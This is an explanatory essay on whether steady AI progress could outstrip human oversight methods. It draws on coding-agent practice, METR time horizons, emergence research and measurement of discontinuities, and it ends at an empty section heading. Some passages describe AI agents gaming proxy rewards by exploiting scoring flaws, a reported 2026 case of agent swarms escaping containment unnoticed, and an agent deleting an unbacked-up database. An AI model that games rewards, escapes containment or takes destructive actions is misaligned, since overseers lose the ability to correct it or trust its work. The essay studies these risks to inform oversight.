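# Whether Gradual AI Progress Creates New Kinds of Situation for Human Oversight

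## What counts as a capability gain, human oversight and a change in kind

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to know what an AI system does, judge whether that is acceptable, and correct or stop the system in time. Developers mostly improve AI systems in small steps, while overseers keep using methods that worked for earlier, weaker systems. It is an open question whether small steps can add up to a situation those methods cannot handle, and whether oversight would then fail gradually or all at once.

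A hypothetical software team uses a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code by itself once given a task. In autumn 2025 the team reads every line the agent writes, but a year later it reads almost none. Working programmers have described most of this change. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, suspected in October of that year that a key skill was knowing when not to review every line, and found the idea "deeply uncomfortable". By the following May, Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admitted to no longer reviewing every line even of production code, which real users depend on. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, took back earlier advice to read everything and described a workplace where a person still approves each change but decides how closely to review it.

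GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, two models of late 2025, seem to have sped up a change that was already under way. The discomfort about skipping lines came before both releases, and the admission about production code came months after them. Willison (2026) came close to attributing the change to these models, writing in a January note that they seemed to get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026), who had programmed for almost four decades, reports writing a last line of code by hand sometime in late 2025 without being aware of it at the time.

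### Measuring a gain

A capability gain means that a new model succeeds at tasks where its predecessor failed, or succeeds more often. The basic tool for measuring gains is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers score a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a benchmark can't distinguish a really bad model from an extremely bad one, because both score 0%, and that the same problem occurs at 100%.

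A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its index from 41 benchmarks and estimates the difficulty of each from the results of models tested on several of them. The scale is a convention. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to these two. An Elo rating, familiar from chess, is a skill score in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. It can be used for AI models wherever two of them can compete directly.

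METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The hours measure how long a human expert would take, not how long the system works alone, as people often assume. The success rate is an average across tasks, so a system with a two-hour time horizon does not necessarily have a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached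 about a human work week by November 2026 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That figure covers work with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. So models may improve at one kind of task with little or no improvement at another.

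Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say how big any given step in AI progress is, because AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50% better. The time horizon has the same problem, even though it is measured in minutes and hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the pace of progress are more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of METR's analysis, while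 a systematic error in the human timings could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Knowing, judging and correcting

None of these scales measures anything about the overseers. Overseers have to know what a system is doing, judge it and correct it, and they can fail at any one of these tasks while still managing the other two. Whether a capability gain matters to them depends on which task it affects.

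Oversight can fail simply because people don't know what an AI system is doing, even when the behaviour is plainly unacceptable. In the summer of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, swarms of AI agents from leading firms broke containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' awareness. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, names four things overseers can observe: a model's internal computations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts), its actions in the outside world, and the messages that agents send one another. Developers do not routinely track many of the properties that make these useful for oversight, so overseers could lose some of this information without noticing.

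Reviewers can misjudge work even when all of it is in front of them. Osmani, an engineer, cites an Anthropic analysis which found that an automated reviewer would have caught, before release, roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Osmani infers that most of those bugs had got past careful people who were looking directly at the change, and guesses that code that fails in use often looks fine when read. Willison reports a related difficulty from experience. A hundred recorded changes, a good introduction and thorough tests used to be a sign that someone had taken care over a project. An agent can now produce all of that in half an hour, and Willison cannot tell careful projects from careless ones by looking, even when the projects are Willison's own.

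Whether people can correct an AI agent's mistake in time depends on how fast the agent acts and whether they can undo what it did. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database that has no backup. The log clearly shows the deletion, and any engineer would have forbidden it, but no one opens the log until an hour later, when the data is already lost. With a backup, an engineer could have restored the database, and the delay would have been only a nuisance.

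None of this shows that the team in the opening case has lost oversight. People in large organisations have always relied on work they haven't read. Willison recalls managing engineers who used another team's image-resizing software without reading its code, and looked at it only when something broke. It bothers Willison that a coding agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose and cannot answer for its mistakes. Osmani would reply that a person is still responsible for the decision to ship. Either way, reading every line is one of several methods of oversight, so a team can stop doing it and still oversee the work in other ways.

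### The test for a change in kind

A change in kind is a change after which an oversight method fails and doing more of the same does not restore it.

The test excludes, for example, an office that receives twice as many incident reports as last year and hires twice as many equally skilled people to read them. Each report gets the same attention as before, so the office has a bigger wage bill but no new kind of problem. This works because each report can be read separately. METR relies on the same property when it decides what counts as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share them out. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

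If a proof is too long for any one reader to follow, but each step is clear to somebody, many readers can divide up the steps and certify the whole, though perhaps none of them will understand why the theorem is true. But if one step defeats every mathematician who reads it, adding a thousand more of the same ability doesn't help, and reading has failed in the sense of the test. People may still be able to judge the proof by having a computer program check each step, provided that someone writes the proof in a suitable formal language and that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. That is a different method, however, and someone had to build it beforehand. A change in kind makes a method useless, and whether it also ends oversight depends on what other methods are ready.

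Software rarely comes with such an exact statement of what would be acceptable. Ward (2026), in *The last reader*, imagines a senior engineer at a last code review. The tests pass and the feature works, but the engineer cannot follow the code, and an equally skilled colleague could not help. The engineer could ask an AI system to explain the code and trust the explanation instead of reading the code, or could send the code back and demand a readable version. The second option makes Ward's case milder than the proof, because the code may be obscure out of the writer's habit, and the reviewer can still refuse to accept it.

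Many real cases are mixed. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that colleagues used to learn how a system fitted together by reading one another's changes. Extra reviewers can check extra lines, but if each sees only a fraction of the system, nobody gains that understanding of the whole.

By this test, the team in the opening has not yet faced a change in kind. It stopped reading the code because there was too much of it and it was usually right, and with enough money and patience the team could start reading again. It would face a change in kind if the code became impossible to follow, or if faulty code looked as good to a careful reader as correct code.

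The test concerns both a method and what people apply it to, so a score for the AI system alone cannot determine the result. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) wonder whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot answer the question. They are writing about AI itself, but for an overseer a change in budget can also be a change in kind, because a bigger budget may produce work that nobody can follow.

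### Decline, threshold and discontinuity

A jump in AI capability and a breakdown in oversight are different events, though people often speak of them as one. In the simplest case, oversight declines gradually. A team reads 100% of its code, then 90%, then 80%, and the number of missed faults rises roughly in line with the amount of unread code.

A threshold is a point near which a small change in capability or workload makes a large difference to the outcome. A team that can read 10,000 lines a week has no backlog at 9,900 lines, but if the workload rises by 2%, to 10,100, a backlog forms and grows for as long as the load stays there. This is a threshold without a change in kind, because one more reader would clear the backlog.

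A discontinuity is a jump in the trend in capability, regardless of what happens to the overseers. Its size is the time that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index in June 2026 with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. The index had climbed 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, a one-point lead represents about three weeks of progress, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. A score of 180 would have put the new model more than a year ahead of the old pace.

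Expressing jumps as time makes them comparable across measures, but it does not resolve Lewis's complaint about scales. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold jump equals about 13 months of progress wherever it starts, yet Fithian's result implies that some of these jumps are much harder to make than others. The timing of releases also affects how fast progress appears. Lewis imagines a company that holds one far stronger model in reserve. On a chart that only ranks models, releasing that model in one step moves the top up by one place, so progress seems slow. If the company instead released a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the chart would show what looks like an unprecedented burst.

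AI systems can cross a threshold without a discontinuous gain in capability, or make such a gain without crossing a threshold. Models crossed what Willison calls an "invisible capability line" through an incremental improvement. In chess, the best programs already never lose to a human, so a new program could be hundreds of Elo points stronger than the rest and human opponents would keep losing as before.

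### Sudden compared with what

A change is sudden when it happens faster than the people overseeing it can respond, so the same trend can be sudden for one overseer and slow for another. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. A company that can rewrite its review rules in a week will see the horizon rise by less than 5% in that time. A company that needs two years to train a specialist reviewer will see between six and seven doublings, a roughly hundredfold rise, and the reviewer will start work in conditions the training did not anticipate.

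Osmani notes that code review used to keep pace because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, though nobody had planned it that way. Human reading speed hasn't changed, but agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it.

Measurement also takes time to catch up with capability gains. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks in late November. At the reported pace, the time horizon would have more than tripled between May and November. The paper's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

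### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a change in quantity can become a change in kind is much older than machine learning. Its best-known modern statement comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections behave, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules that starts with ammonia, a small pyramid of four atoms that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the flip at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. The laws are the same throughout and the rate only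 falls, but by the end of the series a chemist has to stop treating the flip as something the molecule does. For large crystals, Anderson took "never" to mean not within a time comparable to the age of the universe, so there too the difference in kind depends on how long somebody can wait.

Anderson added two cautions that also apply to AI oversight. Perfectly sharp transitions exist only in the mathematics of infinitely large systems. Real ones come close, so it is safer to describe a large difference near a threshold than exactly at it. Anderson also doubted that simple physical cases were a useful parallel for truly complex biological or cultural ones. The physics shows that such changes are possible, but not whether AI oversight will undergo one.

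Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, applied the idea to AI. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021) warned that foundation models, which developers train once at large scale and then adapt to many tasks, could quickly come to look different. In a 2022 essay that borrowed Anderson's title, Steinhardt argued that future machine learning systems would differ qualitatively from existing ones. The essay used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp ones, such as the nuclear reaction that starts when uranium is packed densely enough. The shift in human societies from everyone farming to most people doing other work was just as great a change, but it took far longer.

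Steinhardt also counted four such shifts in machine learning, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and predicted that trends would break more and more often, making forecasts that simply extend past trends increasingly wrong. Four cases is a small sample, and Steinhardt conceded that the list probably favoured recent and striking ones.

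## How steady gains produce sudden changes in what a system can do

Four past shifts are too few to forecast from, but simple arithmetic explains why such shifts can happen. Researchers often see improvement in something small, such as an AI system's accuracy on a single step. People care more about whether the system finishes the job, beats its opponent or has every ability the job demands, and that can change quickly while step accuracy improves slowly.

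### Tasks with many steps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a system gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Solving for n gives the horizon H, the number of steps at which the success rate has dropped to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, small differences in accuracy give very different horizons.

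| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Accuracies of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second means one mistake in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred. When mistakes are rare, the horizon (the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

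*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. As accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, the horizon doubles each time, from one step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, so a chart of accuracy flattens while the horizon grows exponentially.

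The change is fast but not instantaneous. For a task of fixed length, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate falls about 22-fold, or about four and a half halvings. If the error rate halves every 3.6 months, matching the doubling time Faisal reported for the time horizon, the transition takes about 16 months.

### Errors that depend on earlier errors

The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of success, whatever came before, and the system never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first condition with a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

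The experiment tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with instructions to answer without reasoning first. The models had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones did just as well on a single turn.

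To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' record of their own earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, because the models performed less well on long inputs. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the record, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone reduced accuracy little, but past mistakes still made new ones more likely.

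This second effect matters only in tasks where someone could still correct a mistake, because a model that has just made one is less reliable than usual. In a task that a single mistake would ruin, the first wrong total has already caused failure before the effect begins.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after one with no errors. One possible explanation is that developers train such models to succeed at tasks, not just to predict likely text. Another is that the models' earlier reasoning is dropped from the record, so they approach each turn afresh.

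Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% success. By the formula, 120 steps at that success rate requires an accuracy of about 99.8% per step and 2,176 steps requires about 99.99%, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding numbers is much tidier than real work, though, and Sinha and colleagues call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

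The other condition, that systems never repair mistakes, is false for an agent that runs its own tests. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Then only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. The agent's first attempts are no better than before, so a benchmark that scored only those would show no change.

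### Failure per minute instead of per step

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures tasks by how long they would take a person. In its model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. This is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

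The model also predicts that higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. Tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and for 99% success they should be about one seventieth as long. METR's early data fitted this fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different skill.

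In February 2026 Ord changed position, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve. In this curve, the success rate on a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in the original model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

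The choice of k greatly changes the estimated time horizon at high reliability. A hypothetical agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% success on tasks of about 35 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about two minutes if k were 0.6. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the flexible one, but it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

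Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such curves cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task. Every task could have a constant failure rate, with some tasks much harder than others. Nearly all the successes among long tasks would then come from the easy ones, so the average success rate would drop more and more slowly, just as it would if agents became more reliable during a task. Zhao proves that the same curves could arise even if the failure rate rose during each task.

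In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its time horizon and always failed on others, which suggests that tasks of similar length can differ widely in difficulty for a model. The average success rate across such tasks can rise smoothly while the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on many of them. A company that uses an agent for one job may therefore see a more sudden change than the benchmark shows.

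Zhao also checked whether the chance of getting a step right depends on the length of the whole task. The test was a chain of small calculations, with a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when another 24 steps followed. The main reason seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model showed a wider gap on longer chains. Better accuracy per step still lets a system finish longer tasks, but accuracy on short tasks is not enough to calculate how much longer.

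### Contests between two sides

Some outcomes depend on an opponent as well. A spam filter has to outdo the people who write spam, and an overseer may have to outdo a system that hides its mistakes. By the formula behind Elo ratings, if the opponent is rated d points higher, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player who is level with the opponent expects to score 50%. At 100 points behind, the expected score is 36%, at 200 points 24% and at 400 points 9%. The curve is steepest between equals. Falling 50 points behind an equal opponent costs seven percentage points, but falling from 400 points behind to 450 costs only two.

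Chess is a popular example of steady progress producing a sudden result. According to an often-repeated anecdote, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades. A grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

The anecdote's figures are inconsistent. A player who scores 90% is about 382 Elo points ahead. After ten years of gaining 50 points a year, the program would lead by 118 points, and the grandmaster would score about 34%, not 10%. Falling from 90% to 10% takes a shift of about 763 points, which requires just over 15 years at the stated pace, or about 76 points a year for ten years. Steady progress does turn a favourite into an underdog, but at 50 points a year it takes longer than the anecdote suggests.

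As a program steadily improves against a human player, the player's chance of winning falls more sharply for a long match than for a single game. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 100 points above the program wins 64% of games and has about a 91% chance of winning a 21-game match. If the program gains 50 points a year on the player, it will be 100 points ahead after four years, and the player's chance of winning will have fallen to 36% for a game and about 9% for a match. The same steady progress therefore looks more sudden when the outcome people care about depends on a whole match rather than a single game.

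A popular story, often told alongside the chess one, is that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Farmers who need one source of power buy whichever does the work more cheaply, so they will choose a tractor over a horse even if it is only slightly cheaper. If all farmers had faced the same costs, they would all have switched at once. But costs differed between farms, and even on these figures the number of horses fell by about 11% a year. That is sudden compared with two centuries of engine development, but slow enough for farmers to plan for.

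### Abilities that a job needs all at once

Many jobs need several abilities together. To fix a fault in a large program, a coding agent has to understand the report, find the right part of the code, write the change, test it and recover if the test fails. Suppose these five abilities are independent and each works half the time. The agent then fixes only 3% of faults. If each ability improves until it works 90% of the time, the agent fixes 59%.

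Most of that gain comes late. Raising all five abilities from 50% to 60% adds less than five percentage points to the share of faults the agent fixes, while raising them from 80% to 90% adds 26. A manager who tried the agent early on might reasonably have decided it was useless and not worth testing again soon.

One weak ability can also limit how often the agent succeeds. If four of the abilities work 99% of the time and the fifth only 10%, the agent succeeds in just under 10% of cases. Improving the fifth to 90% raises its success rate to 86%. Someone tracking only the other four abilities would have seen no change.

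These figures depend on the abilities being independent. If all five rested on one general skill and always succeeded or failed together, the agent would fix 50% of faults at the start and 90% at the end, with no late surge. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. A shared skill makes the late surge gentler, but it also makes the abilities more likely to improve at around the same time.

The AI benchmark MMLU is a simple example of a joint requirement. It consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and a model needs both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the format produces the sudden jumps in scores. A model may have the necessary knowledge for some time before it can give answers in that format.

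### Whether the jumps are artefacts of measurement

Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in AI abilities are real or come from the way people score them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the argument. Drawing on Anderson and Steinhardt, it defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, a test of simple arithmetic such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion.

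The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford gave a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. As with the five abilities above, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. If researchers count wrong digits instead, the average falls smoothly from 2.5 to 0.5 as the model improves.

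"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method could explain sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jump appeared when whole answers were marked right or wrong, but counting errors digit by digit showed a smooth improvement. Even with all-or-nothing scoring, the small models scored above zero when they were asked many more questions. Earlier tests had been too short to detect such rare successes.

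Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

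Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could make steady improvement look sudden. They doubted that this explained everything, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require getting a string of digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming models could never have emergent abilities.

The scoring argument has a limit, because many real outcomes are pass or fail. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a burglar facing five locks must open all of them to get in. For these outcomes, a strict score describes the result correctly, while a smooth score shows only how close the system is to succeeding. Other outcomes are gradual. A translation with one clumsy word is nearly as useful as a perfect one, so marking it as a failure would exaggerate how suddenly translation improved. Schaeffer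 and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds.

Later work found jumps that remain even with continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, the average error they make when predicting text. On two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous score.

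The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several more tasks where sudden jumps still appear under continuous scoring. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps in BIG-Bench. That formula would not have counted successive scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% as emergent, despite the leap from 20% to 90%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

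### Jumps that happen by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two camps. Most studies train only one model of each size, so nobody can tell how much of a jump in performance is luck. They trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points and tested them on adding numbers longer than any they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed almost completely. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the typical model went abruptly from failure to success once success became more common than failure.

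They found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of it and retraining 80 copies on different mixtures of text. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored around zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. When the share of MMLU questions rose above 20%, all the copies scored roughly 25% or better. The split at 10% also appeared under a continuous score, so it was not a result of strict marking.

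Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the odds themselves. In the addition experiment, very small models never succeeded, but at a certain size some suddenly did. Most models of that size still failed, so a researcher who trained only one would probably have concluded that the ability needed a much larger model.

Suppose a small model has a 10% chance of learning some ability, a medium one 50% and a large one 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size might see the ability appear only in the large model, while another developer using the same methods might see it first appear in the medium one. Both would observe a real jump, but the model size at which it occurs depends partly on chance.

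Chance also affects when a single model gains an ability during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined five sizes of small language model, each trained from ten different starting points. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a particular task.

### How far people can predict a jump

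Developers would like to predict a jump in capability before training the model that makes it. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training computation, predict average error well but are much less useful for particular tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to extend them to specific tasks as "substantially noisier and less reliable".

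Negative results can mislead developers too. Wei and colleagues describe a test called Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design or training method. Google later scored above chance with a much larger model of broadly the same design, so scaling up would have been enough.

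Finer measurement helps somewhat. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises several attempts. One of them, PassUntil, measures even tiny chances of success, so researchers can use small models to predict how likely a larger one is to solve a given problem. In another, researchers give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and use that shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. Both methods require choosing the task in advance.

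Researchers can also look inside a model for early signs of a new ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. During training, each one learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. An internal component that looks back at the previous word always formed first. Once it formed, Howe could forecast when the ability would arrive, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. The training loss ranked the models equally well but gave almost no notice, since it changed only as the ability appeared.

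Howe then looked for cases where the forecasting rule would fail. In an artificial language where looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, the component also formed in ten models that could not acquire the ability, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten. A stricter rule, which also required early signs in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose internal workings researchers already understand, so researchers cannot use the method on an ability they have not thought of.

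Some jumps come from how people use a model rather than from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once told to work step by step. A forecast based on model size would have missed this improvement. The report also says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will solve the problem.

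### When a system starts doing something else

In all of these cases, a system gets better or worse at the task it was given. A more capable system may also switch to different behaviour. Developers often train agents with a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what they want. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of cars on a motorway could score well by keeping most cars off it.

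In 2022, researchers tested what happens as agents trained on flawed proxy rewards become more capable. They varied the size of the agents' models, how finely the agents could control their actions, how clearly they could observe their surroundings and how long they trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed in kind at a certain threshold of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. The researchers warned that such shifts make AI systems harder to monitor, and tested several simple methods for detecting agents that had gone wrong.

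Suppose an agent can do a job as intended, which earns 10 points on both the proxy and the true measure. It can also try to exploit a flaw in the scoring, which earns 15 proxy points if it works but has no true value. When the exploit works 60% of the time, it earns 9 proxy points on average, so an agent that picks the higher-scoring option does the job. When practice raises the success rate to 70%, the exploit earns 10.5 on average, and the agent stops doing the job. Its average proxy score rises by half a point, while the true value falls from 10 to zero.

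## How continuous AI progress has been

A steady trend can produce sudden results, so a sudden result does not show that the trend itself has jumped. To find out whether it has, researchers need a long record of AI progress and a way to measure departures from the trend.

### Measuring a jump

One such method comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts on whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) would arrive abruptly. The group extends the past trend in some measure of progress, looks for advances well above it, and states the size of each jump in years of past progress. In one set of ratings for chess programs, a jump in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of past progress. At the 50 Elo points a year in the popular chess story, that would be more than 250 points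 at once.

Jumps of more than about ten years of progress appear to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified around five on measures that people cared about, and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. Five cases are too few to show what large jumps have in common, and estimating how often they happen would also require knowing how many trends had no jump. The count also depends on judgement about how to extend each trend.

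AI Impacts left out measures that start from zero. For example, the number of scooters made by a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress by this method. Such jumps are common but usually unimportant, because they barely change broader measures, such as the total number of scooters.

AI could still be more prone to jumps than other technologies. One argument is that a developer who has built an advanced system can run a huge number of copies almost immediately. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software, and that each copy usually replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Another argument is that a system cannot replace a person until its weakest skill is good enough, by which time its other skills may be far better than human. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing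 bicycles by the time they are safe enough to allow on the road, so bicycle safety would improve abruptly when they arrived. AI Impacts replied that new technology can usually help people with part of a job before it takes over the whole. It found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open.

### Faster progress without a jump

Progress can speed up a great deal without jumping. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour. After a year, the horizon will be about 3.3 hours if it doubles every 7 months, or about 10 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. Even on the faster curve, it rises by only about 21% a month.

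How often people check the system also matters. At the slower rate, a tenfold rise would take about 23 months. Someone who expected that rate and checked only once a year would find the system about 11 months ahead of schedule, and could not tell whether it had got there in one step or many.

### METR's record of time horizons

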